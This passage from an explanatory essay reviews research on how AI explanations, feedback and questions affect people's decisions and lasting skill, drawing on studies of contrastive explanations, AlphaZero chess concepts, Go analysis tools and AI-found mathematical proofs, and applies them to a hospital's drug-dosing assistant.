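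Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, built a system that writes explanations of this kind without first asking people what they think. People had to choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person, such as Natalie, who is 62 and retired, does little exercise, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The system has four modules.

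1. **The task model** chooses an exercise. For Natalie it chooses pilates.
2. **The human model** predicts what people are likely to choose instead. Buçinca and colleagues trained it on choices that lay people had made without AI. For Natalie it predicts resistance training.
3. **The contrast module** finds where the two choices differ. For each feature, such as flexibility, it calculates *weight × (fit of pilates − fit of resistance training)*. A positive result favours the AI's choice, a negative one favours the human choice, and features with a result of zero drop out.
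4. **The presentation module**, which uses GPT-4, turns the remaining differences into sentences and adds everyday facts that the reader may lack.

The explanation Natalie gets is that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. An ordinary explanation, which Buçinca and colleagues call "unilateral", lists everything in favour of pilates, including that she can do it indoors.

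The analysis included 628 people. Each chose exercises for five characters without help, then for 14 with one of five kinds of help, and finally for five new characters without help. For the middle stage, the researchers simulated an AI that was right about ten of the 14 characters. The final scores in the table are adjusted for how people did on the first five.

| Help with the 14 characters | Correct afterwards, alone | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
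|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with the predicted human answer | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own answer, given first | 43% | 59% |

People who read contrasts with the predicted answer did significantly better afterwards than people who read ordinary explanations (p = 0.02). The eight-point gap is less than half a question out of five, but it came from changing only the explanation. During the middle stage, the two groups were about equally accurate, at 56% and 58%, while people without AI scored 31%.

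The comparison with random alternatives is less certain. If the benefit comes from anticipating people's mistakes, a contrast with the predicted answer should teach more than a contrast with a random exercise. Scores were 47% with the predicted answer and 41% with a random exercise, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). That may be because, as Buçinca and colleagues point out, a random exercise usually met some of the character's needs, so it was often a sensible alternative too. So far, the evidence that these explanations teach more than ordinary ones is stronger than the evidence that predicting the human answer is the reason.

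The last group didn't learn significantly more than people who read ordinary explanations, even though the system had a perfect record of what they thought from their own answers. One possible reason is that they got an ordinary explanation whenever they agreed with the AI. They also felt less competent and less free than people who read the other contrasts, perhaps because they kept reading why they were wrong. Feeling competent didn't correlate with learning in this experiment.

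None of the contrasts made people noticeably better at rejecting wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, the alternative it offered was even worse, so people were comparing two bad answers. Buçinca and colleagues cite a fact-checking study in which seeing arguments on both sides of a claim did reduce overreliance.

The final test followed within minutes, and nobody knows how long the gains last. The gains also varied between people. After seeing contrasts with the predicted answer, people who scored high on a measure of open-minded thinking got 52% right, and those who scored low got 42%.

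A hospital would need records of decisions its doctors made without the AI to train a model that predicts their choices, though Buçinca and colleagues suggest that an established guideline could supply the likely answer instead. If the answer that the explanations attribute to "many doctors" rarely matches what the ward's doctors write down first, the explanations are correcting a mistake those doctors rarely make.

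### Does it matter why people check?

Christoph Trattner's *Verification Learning Theory*, posted in October 2026, offers one account of why some arrangements teach and others don't. It applies when people get a correct explanation from a source other than the AI after every case. The theory holds that people then learn mainly from the checks they make themselves, and that they learn the same amount from a check whatever prompted it. A check is a real attempt to apply the relevant rule before reading the explanation, even if the attempt fails. Copying a correct answer from the AI doesn't count.

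One way to prompt a check is to ask something that the recommendation can't answer. After seeing that the assistant advises half the dose, the doctor might have to say which of these changes would alter the advice:

- the patient is 74 instead of 84, with the same kidney result;
- a new test shows that the kidneys have recovered;
- the patient takes the tablets with breakfast instead of lunch.

Knowing that the answer is "half" doesn't help. The doctor has to use the reason.

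The other way is to give people grounds for doubt. The theory assumes that people combine what they have heard about an AI with what they have seen of it:

perceived reliability = (κ × stated reliability + right answers seen) ÷ (κ + answers seen)

Here κ is the number of observed answers that the statement counts for in their estimate. If a doctor hears that the assistant is right 80% of the time, gives that statement the weight of ten answers, and then sees 24 right answers in a row, the doctor's estimate rises to (8 + 24) ÷ 34, or 94%, and the warning loses most of its effect. This leads to what Trattner calls the "accuracy paradox," in which people may learn less from an assistant that is always right than from one that they know makes mistakes.

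All of this still needs testing on people, because Trattner has run only simulations. The simulated people checked 16% of claims when they believed the AI was always right, 40% when they had heard that it sometimes erred, and 57% when it did err. Three months later, the second and third groups were 2.4 and 3.6 points more accurate than the first. A question that forced a check on every claim added 5.8 points. These numbers follow from the model's assumptions, so they aren't evidence that the assumptions are true.

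The proposed experiment would give everyone an AI that is always right, but tell half of them that it is sometimes wrong. In each half, some people could copy the AI's answers, and others would have to answer questions that require checking them. According to the theory, the warning should help the people who can copy and make no difference to the others. On a rival account, doubt also makes each check more thorough, so the warning should help both groups.

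Telling the two accounts apart could be very difficult. Trattner estimates that an experiment needs about 530 people per group to rule out a two-point difference. But in his simulation, the warning added only 0.9 points for people who had to check anyway, even when doubt doubled what they learned from each check.

A ward can try such questions without waiting for the result. They take little effort and also test whether a doctor can use the reason. The ward shouldn't make its assistant less accurate based on a simulation alone. The theory also assumes that someone reliably supplies the right explanation after each case, and on a ward the pharmacist would probably have to do this.

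### Let people find out whether they were right

Most experiments on AI advice never tell people whether their decisions were correct. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; earlier version December 2025) argues that researchers have therefore underestimated what people can achieve with AI. It re-examines 74 studies from an earlier review, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Only ten of the studies told people the right answer after each case. The typical study was a single session of 30 cases with no practice.

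Berger and colleagues compared how well a person and an AI did together with how well the better of the two did alone. When people got explanations but no feedback, the pair did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When people got both, the pair did better by 0.30, although the margin of error for that figure includes zero. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

This is a reasonable criticism of the field, and it may apply to much of the evidence on rationales and reliance, including experiments in which people could not discover that a persuasive explanation was wrong. But the comparison is between different studies, none of which varied feedback experimentally. Only 24 of the 172 results with explanations also involved feedback. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

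Feedback on whether the assistant was right may teach a doctor only when to trust it. To learn about the drug, the doctor also needs to know why the answer was right. In the meal experiments, people who answered alone and then read the right answer with its explanation did learn.

Feedback is easy to provide when the answer will become known anyway. A blood test can show within days whether a dose was about right, and someone only has to send the result to the doctor who chose it. In other settings the answer may be late, ambiguous or absent, as with the rejected entries at MIT Solve. It is a warning sign if doctors get better at predicting the assistant's mistakes but no better at working out doses alone.

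### Match the arrangement to the aim

No arrangement has done well on all three aims, and several haven't had a test on one of them.

| Arrangement | A correct decision now | Catching the AI's errors | Lasting skill | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation with a rationale | Good if the AI is usually right | Often worse than the recommendation alone | Little more than from the recommendation alone | Almost no time |
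| Answer first, wait or ask | About the same | Better in some tasks, no better in others | Little from answering first | Time, and some good advice ignored |
| Reasons without a recommendation | Good only if the reason leads to the answer | Better, but people also miss good advice | Good in the meal experiments | Effort |
| Evidence for and against | Better in one experiment, no better in another | Better in one experiment | Untested | Time in one experiment, and some good advice ignored |
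| Questions | Depends on the question | Better for flawed arguments and AI plans | Promising in theory if people can't copy the answer | Time to answer and to read answers |
| Contrast with a likely human answer | Same as an ordinary explanation | No better | Better than an ordinary explanation, at least for a few minutes | Data on what people usually choose |
| Feedback on outcomes, with explanations | Promising, but only from comparisons between studies | Plausible | Good in the meal experiments | Someone has to find out and report the answer |

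Suppose the ward handles 40 of the assistant's recommendations a day and has 20 minutes a day for extra work. If doctors took half a minute to write down a dose first for each recommendation, they would use all 20 minutes, mostly on prescriptions where a mistake is easy to correct.

The team could divide the cases instead. For 30 routine prescriptions, the doctor sees the recommendation beside the latest kidney result and the share of the drug that the kidneys remove, which are the facts needed to check it. This takes no extra time. For eight prescriptions of drugs with a narrow margin between too low and too high a dose, the doctor writes a dose before seeing the assistant's, which takes about a minute each time. The team should choose these eight by drug, not by the assistant's confidence, because an assistant that has misread the kidney result may still be very confident.

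That leaves 12 minutes, enough for two five-minute teaching cases. In each, a trainee gets the facts without a recommendation and works out a dose. The screen then shows how the right dose differs from the one in the ward's guideline, and the trainee answers a question about which change in the patient would alter the right dose. The pharmacist confirms the answer and, when the blood test comes back, tells the trainee how the dose turned out.

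After a month, the team can review the doctors' first answers on the eight risky prescriptions. If those answers are nearly always the usual dose, or doctors never change them, the team should stop collecting them and use the eight minutes for a pharmacist's check. The teaching cases need a different test, on new drugs with the assistant off. If the ward could spare only ten minutes a day, it would have to choose between the risky prescriptions and the teaching cases. A ward of experienced doctors who will keep the assistant should prioritize the risky prescriptions. For a trainee who leaves in the spring, the teaching cases matter more, and the pharmacist can check the risky doses until then.

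## Work through the AI's reasoning: chess, Go and mathematics

A trainee who learns about clearance is learning something the pharmacist already knows. In chess, Go and mathematics, AI systems have found things that no human knew, so no human could teach these things to others. Some experts have still come to understand part of what the systems found, and a hospital can copy some of the methods these experts used.

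### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. It gives no reasons for its moves. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people could learn.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers, and its search looks ahead through possible moves. Schut and colleagues compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a set of weights, *v*, that separated the two:

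make Σ|*vᵢ*| as small as possible, with *v* · *z⁺* ≥ *v* · *z⁻* at every step

Here *z⁺* is the network's list of numbers for a position on the preferred line, and *z⁻* is the list for the matching position on a rejected line. The weighted total must be at least as high on the preferred line as on the rejected one. If the plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Keeping the weights small leaves most of them at zero. The remaining weights form a compact pattern, which the paper calls a concept.

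The researchers also tested the method on themes that chess players already have names for. When they strengthened a theme's pattern inside the network, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme. The patterns therefore seem to affect its play, whereas a written rationale may have no effect on the answer it accompanies.

Most of the candidate concepts were no use for teaching. Schut and colleagues trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions for each concept, tested it on other examples, and compared the results with those from training on random positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reproduce it more accurately than patterns from human games could, which removed 27.1% of the rest and left about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

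Four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then took a similar test. They first chose moves in 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each concept. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
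|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

In one of the early puzzles, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first played the bishop to g5, provoking Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king, a benefit that is easy to overlook. In one continuation, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which works with the pawn on its new square but would lose if the pawn were still on its original square.

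After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster called the move "clever as it provokes h6" and pointed out that the pawn on h6 would give White a target for a later attack. The grandmaster had found none of AlphaZero's plans in the first four puzzles on this concept, but found two out of four in the new ones. The grandmaster could explain the idea and use it in positions that looked different, which is close to what Hills asks for.

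A grandmaster did not grasp another concept, about valuing space more than material. In one of the early puzzles, the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move and understood the general plan, but missed a quiet queen move that was part of it. In a later puzzle, the grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's pawn advance because Black could reply with a rook move. AlphaZero had predicted that reply and evaluated the rook as badly placed.

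### How much did the grandmasters learn?

Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 52. The fourth player improved by one puzzle. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty varied, so the later puzzles may also have been easier.

The grandmasters had no comparison group, unlike the weaker versions of AlphaZero. Without a second group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, nobody can tell whether the players learned particular concepts or just got used to AlphaZero's style, such as its willingness to give up material for space. Learning to predict a program is less of a problem in chess than on the ward, though, because AlphaZero's move is very likely the better one. The scoring may also have missed some learning, since players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the new puzzles and then chose another.

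The grandmasters saw moves and continuations without any explanation in words, and worked out the reasons themselves. They could do this because they already knew a great deal about chess. A beginner with the same material would probably have learned very little. The grandmasters couldn't test their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it would respond, and Schut and colleagues suggest trying this next.

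### Go players and their analysis tools

Go players have been able to work through an AI's reasoning for years. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and other superhuman programs followed in 2017. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that people played between 1950 and 2021. The program KataGo estimated how much the chance of winning after each move differed from the chance after the best available move. The quality of human play changed little for the first 66 years, then improved substantially, and players also began to make more novel moves.

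*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) examined what had helped Go players. After AlphaGo's debut, players could study its moves but had no access to the program, and the gap between human and AI play hardly changed. The gap shrank significantly after they got open-source programs with analysis tools, which let them enter a position, compare the program's estimates for different moves, and follow its predicted continuations. The study takes this as suggestive evidence that people need access to an AI's "reasoning process" as well as its moves.

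The timing fits that conclusion, but players may also have needed a year or two to absorb AlphaGo's games. Besides displaying reasoning, the tools let a player enter a move and see at once how bad it was, which AlphaGo's published games couldn't do.

Nearly all the improvement came in the first 50 moves, and none was readily visible from move 51 to move 140. Openings recur, so players can memorise them, whereas later positions are mostly new. Memorisation would therefore explain this pattern at least as well as understanding would, although new ideas about how to start a game would also improve the early moves. To distinguish memorisation from understanding, researchers could give players unfamiliar opening positions in which the memorised move is a mistake.

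### When the rationale is a complete proof

A mathematical proof avoids two of the hospital's problems. If every step follows, the conclusion is true, however the AI arrived at the steps. A program such as Lean can also check the steps, once people or AI systems have written the proof in a formal language. But like Burnyeat's schoolboy, a reader may know that the statements prove a theorem without seeing how they connect.

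The recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is an extreme case. As Pagel (2026) describes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the AI model Claude, announced it on 20 November in four pages. The formal proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Someone who read a line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to get through it, and would probably have forgotten the beginning. (According to a headline in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a human proof emerged while mathematicians were racing to verify the AI's.)

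De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be shareable and intelligible and must give people insight, so the AI's doesn't count as one. This definition seems too strict, since we now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true. But many mathematicians share the worry behind the argument. Goedecke (2026), in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*, quotes a declaration with almost 5,000 signatories that calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Bessis (2026) begins *The fall of the theorem economy* with a similar remark by the mathematician Bill Thurston, that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

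Even an expert may struggle to understand a proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards proving it for much of her career. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes her messages from the night of the release, in which she called the paper "impossible to read" without AI help. She had to ask an AI model what one of the central constructions achieved, because the relevant claims were scattered across the paper. She also suspected there might be another proof that used a more natural construction.

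### What mathematicians did with AI-found arguments

The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three of *n* numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps, and according to an influential hypothesis, no method could do substantially better. In a session without human input, an internal Anthropic model found a method that takes about *n*^1.9992 steps. For a billion numbers, the smaller exponent alone would save less than 2% of the steps, and other overhead makes the method impractical. Its value is in what researchers can learn from it about the problem.

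Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) describe *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* as an effort to "understand, simplify, strengthen, and extend" this algorithm. Its central task is to find selected entries in the product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers. Fast methods split such a product into smaller and smaller pieces, like a branching tree, and compute every entry. The new method follows only the branches needed for the selected entries. This saves work because, in a method based on an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981, each entry has just one end-branch to itself and shares the others with many entries.

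The two researchers changed the argument to make this clear. They replaced one of the model's steps with results that specialists already knew, which showed how the algorithm connects to earlier work. They avoided the usual technical language of tensors, partly to help non-experts and partly because it hides the details that make the method work. They also left out slightly faster versions that were much more complicated.

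They also applied the idea elsewhere, turning the algorithm into a method for looking up single entries on demand and using it to refute three other conjectures in certain cases. They explain where it stops working, too. For instance, it doesn't speed up the search for four numbers that add up to zero, and it only works when the matrices are very long and thin. A hospital would also want a trainee to be able to apply an idea to new cases and explain where it fails.

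Anthropic checked the main results in Lean only after the researchers had finished writing the paper, so the check made the results more certain but contributed nothing to their explanation. Because the researchers used Claude throughout for help with writing and checking details, readers can't tell from the paper exactly how much of the explanation they worked out alone.

Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song did similar work for *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), published in November. The paper is about finding the links with the lowest total weight that connect every point in a network. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson quotes the researchers' statement that AI generated the main ideas. They then worked to "first carefully verify, and then to simplify and clarify the treatment."

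After OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard some computational problems are, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each wrote a follow-up proof. Both aimed for simplicity rather than the best possible result. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists, recommends O'Donnell's proof to readers who want to understand the refutation.

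Formal proofs needn't be a barrier to understanding. Filippo Nuccio, who helps maintain Lean's main library, argues in *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026) that people understand mathematics better by formalising it. This is compatible with the complaints about AI proofs, because writing a formal proof requires a person to work out every connection, while a person who is given one learns only that the connections hold. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026), Letovsky compares formal proofs to computer programs and recalls studying programmers who thought aloud as they maintained software. The comparison suggests that readers can test their understanding of a proof by changing one assumption and working out which parts have to change with it.

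### From a proof to a prescription

The experts in these cases didn't all follow the same procedure, but a ward could use versions of the main steps.

| Step | What experts did | What a ward could do |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | The grandmasters chose a move before seeing AlphaZero's. | Have the trainee work out a dose before seeing the assistant's. |
| Examples | The grandmasters studied four puzzles on each concept. | Group four past patients whose doses depend on the same reason. |
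| Feedback | Go players compared their own moves with a program's estimates. | Show the trainee the blood test and the pharmacist's explanation. |
| Restating | The grandmasters described AlphaZero's plans in their own words. | Ask for the reason without the assistant's wording. |
| Simplifying | Complexity theorists gave up slightly stronger results for clearer proofs. | Have the trainee cross out every fact that doesn't affect the dose. |

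The last step may sound the least useful on a ward, but it can teach a lot. Suppose the assistant recommends half the usual dose because the patient is 84, has kidneys at half strength, takes the tablets with food, and is on a drug that leaves through the kidneys. The trainee crosses out the food, which doesn't matter for this drug. Age goes too, at least in the simple model, because the kidney test already measures the way in which it would affect the dose. Two facts are left: the share of the drug that normally leaves through the kidneys, *f*, and how well the kidneys work compared with normal, *k*. If nothing else has changed, the right fraction of the usual dose is

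1 − *f*(1 − *k*)

With *k* = 0.5, this formula gives all the earlier doses: 50% for *f* = 1, 70% for *f* = 0.6 and 90% for *f* = 0.2. A trainee who derives it no longer has to memorise each dose and can also see what it leaves out, such as a failing liver.

Nobody can work through the AI's reasoning for every prescription. Anthropic gave Alman and Vassilevska Williams the algorithm in September and their paper appeared in October, so two leading specialists spent weeks on one argument. Ward staff can justify spending an afternoon on a reason that will come up hundreds of times, but not on a single patient. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. A pharmacist could similarly start with past cases in which good doctors and the assistant chose different doses. One person can then write a short explanation for everyone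 else, as O'Donnell did, though each reader still has to work through it.

The harder problem is that a ward has no checker like Lean. A mathematician who simplifies a proof too far can find the step that fails, but a doctor can use a bad rule for months without noticing. If most patients over 80 on the ward have kidneys that work at about half strength, a trainee who halves every dose for that age group will see mostly good blood tests, much as if they had used the kidney test. The pharmacist's feedback has to include patients for whom the two rules give different doses, such as an 84-year-old with healthy kidneys, or it will just make the trainee more confident.

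It may also be impossible to teach some of what the assistant has learned. Schut and colleagues discarded more than 98% of their candidate concepts before showing any to a grandmaster, and still failed to teach one of those that remained. If the assistant does well on a certain kind of patient and nobody can work out why, the ward may still have good reason to follow its advice. But the ward should treat that advice as testimony from a source with a good record, and not ask doctors to present the assistant's rationale as their own reasoning.

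Even a complete proof can leave the real disagreement unsettled. Yang (2026), in *Why Correct Answers Are Not Enough*, imagines an AI system that proposes a plan for public services in several districts, with a formal proof that no permitted plan costs less. Residents of some districts object that they would have to wait far too long. The proof is sound, but the residents dispute the requirements it is based on. People can add a limit on waiting times and ask whether any plan meets it, but they have to decide for themselves what the limit should be.

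Medical advice often has the same gap. Maya's arithmetic proves that the smaller doses are steadier, but it can't show that steadiness matters most for a patient who often forgets his evening tablets.
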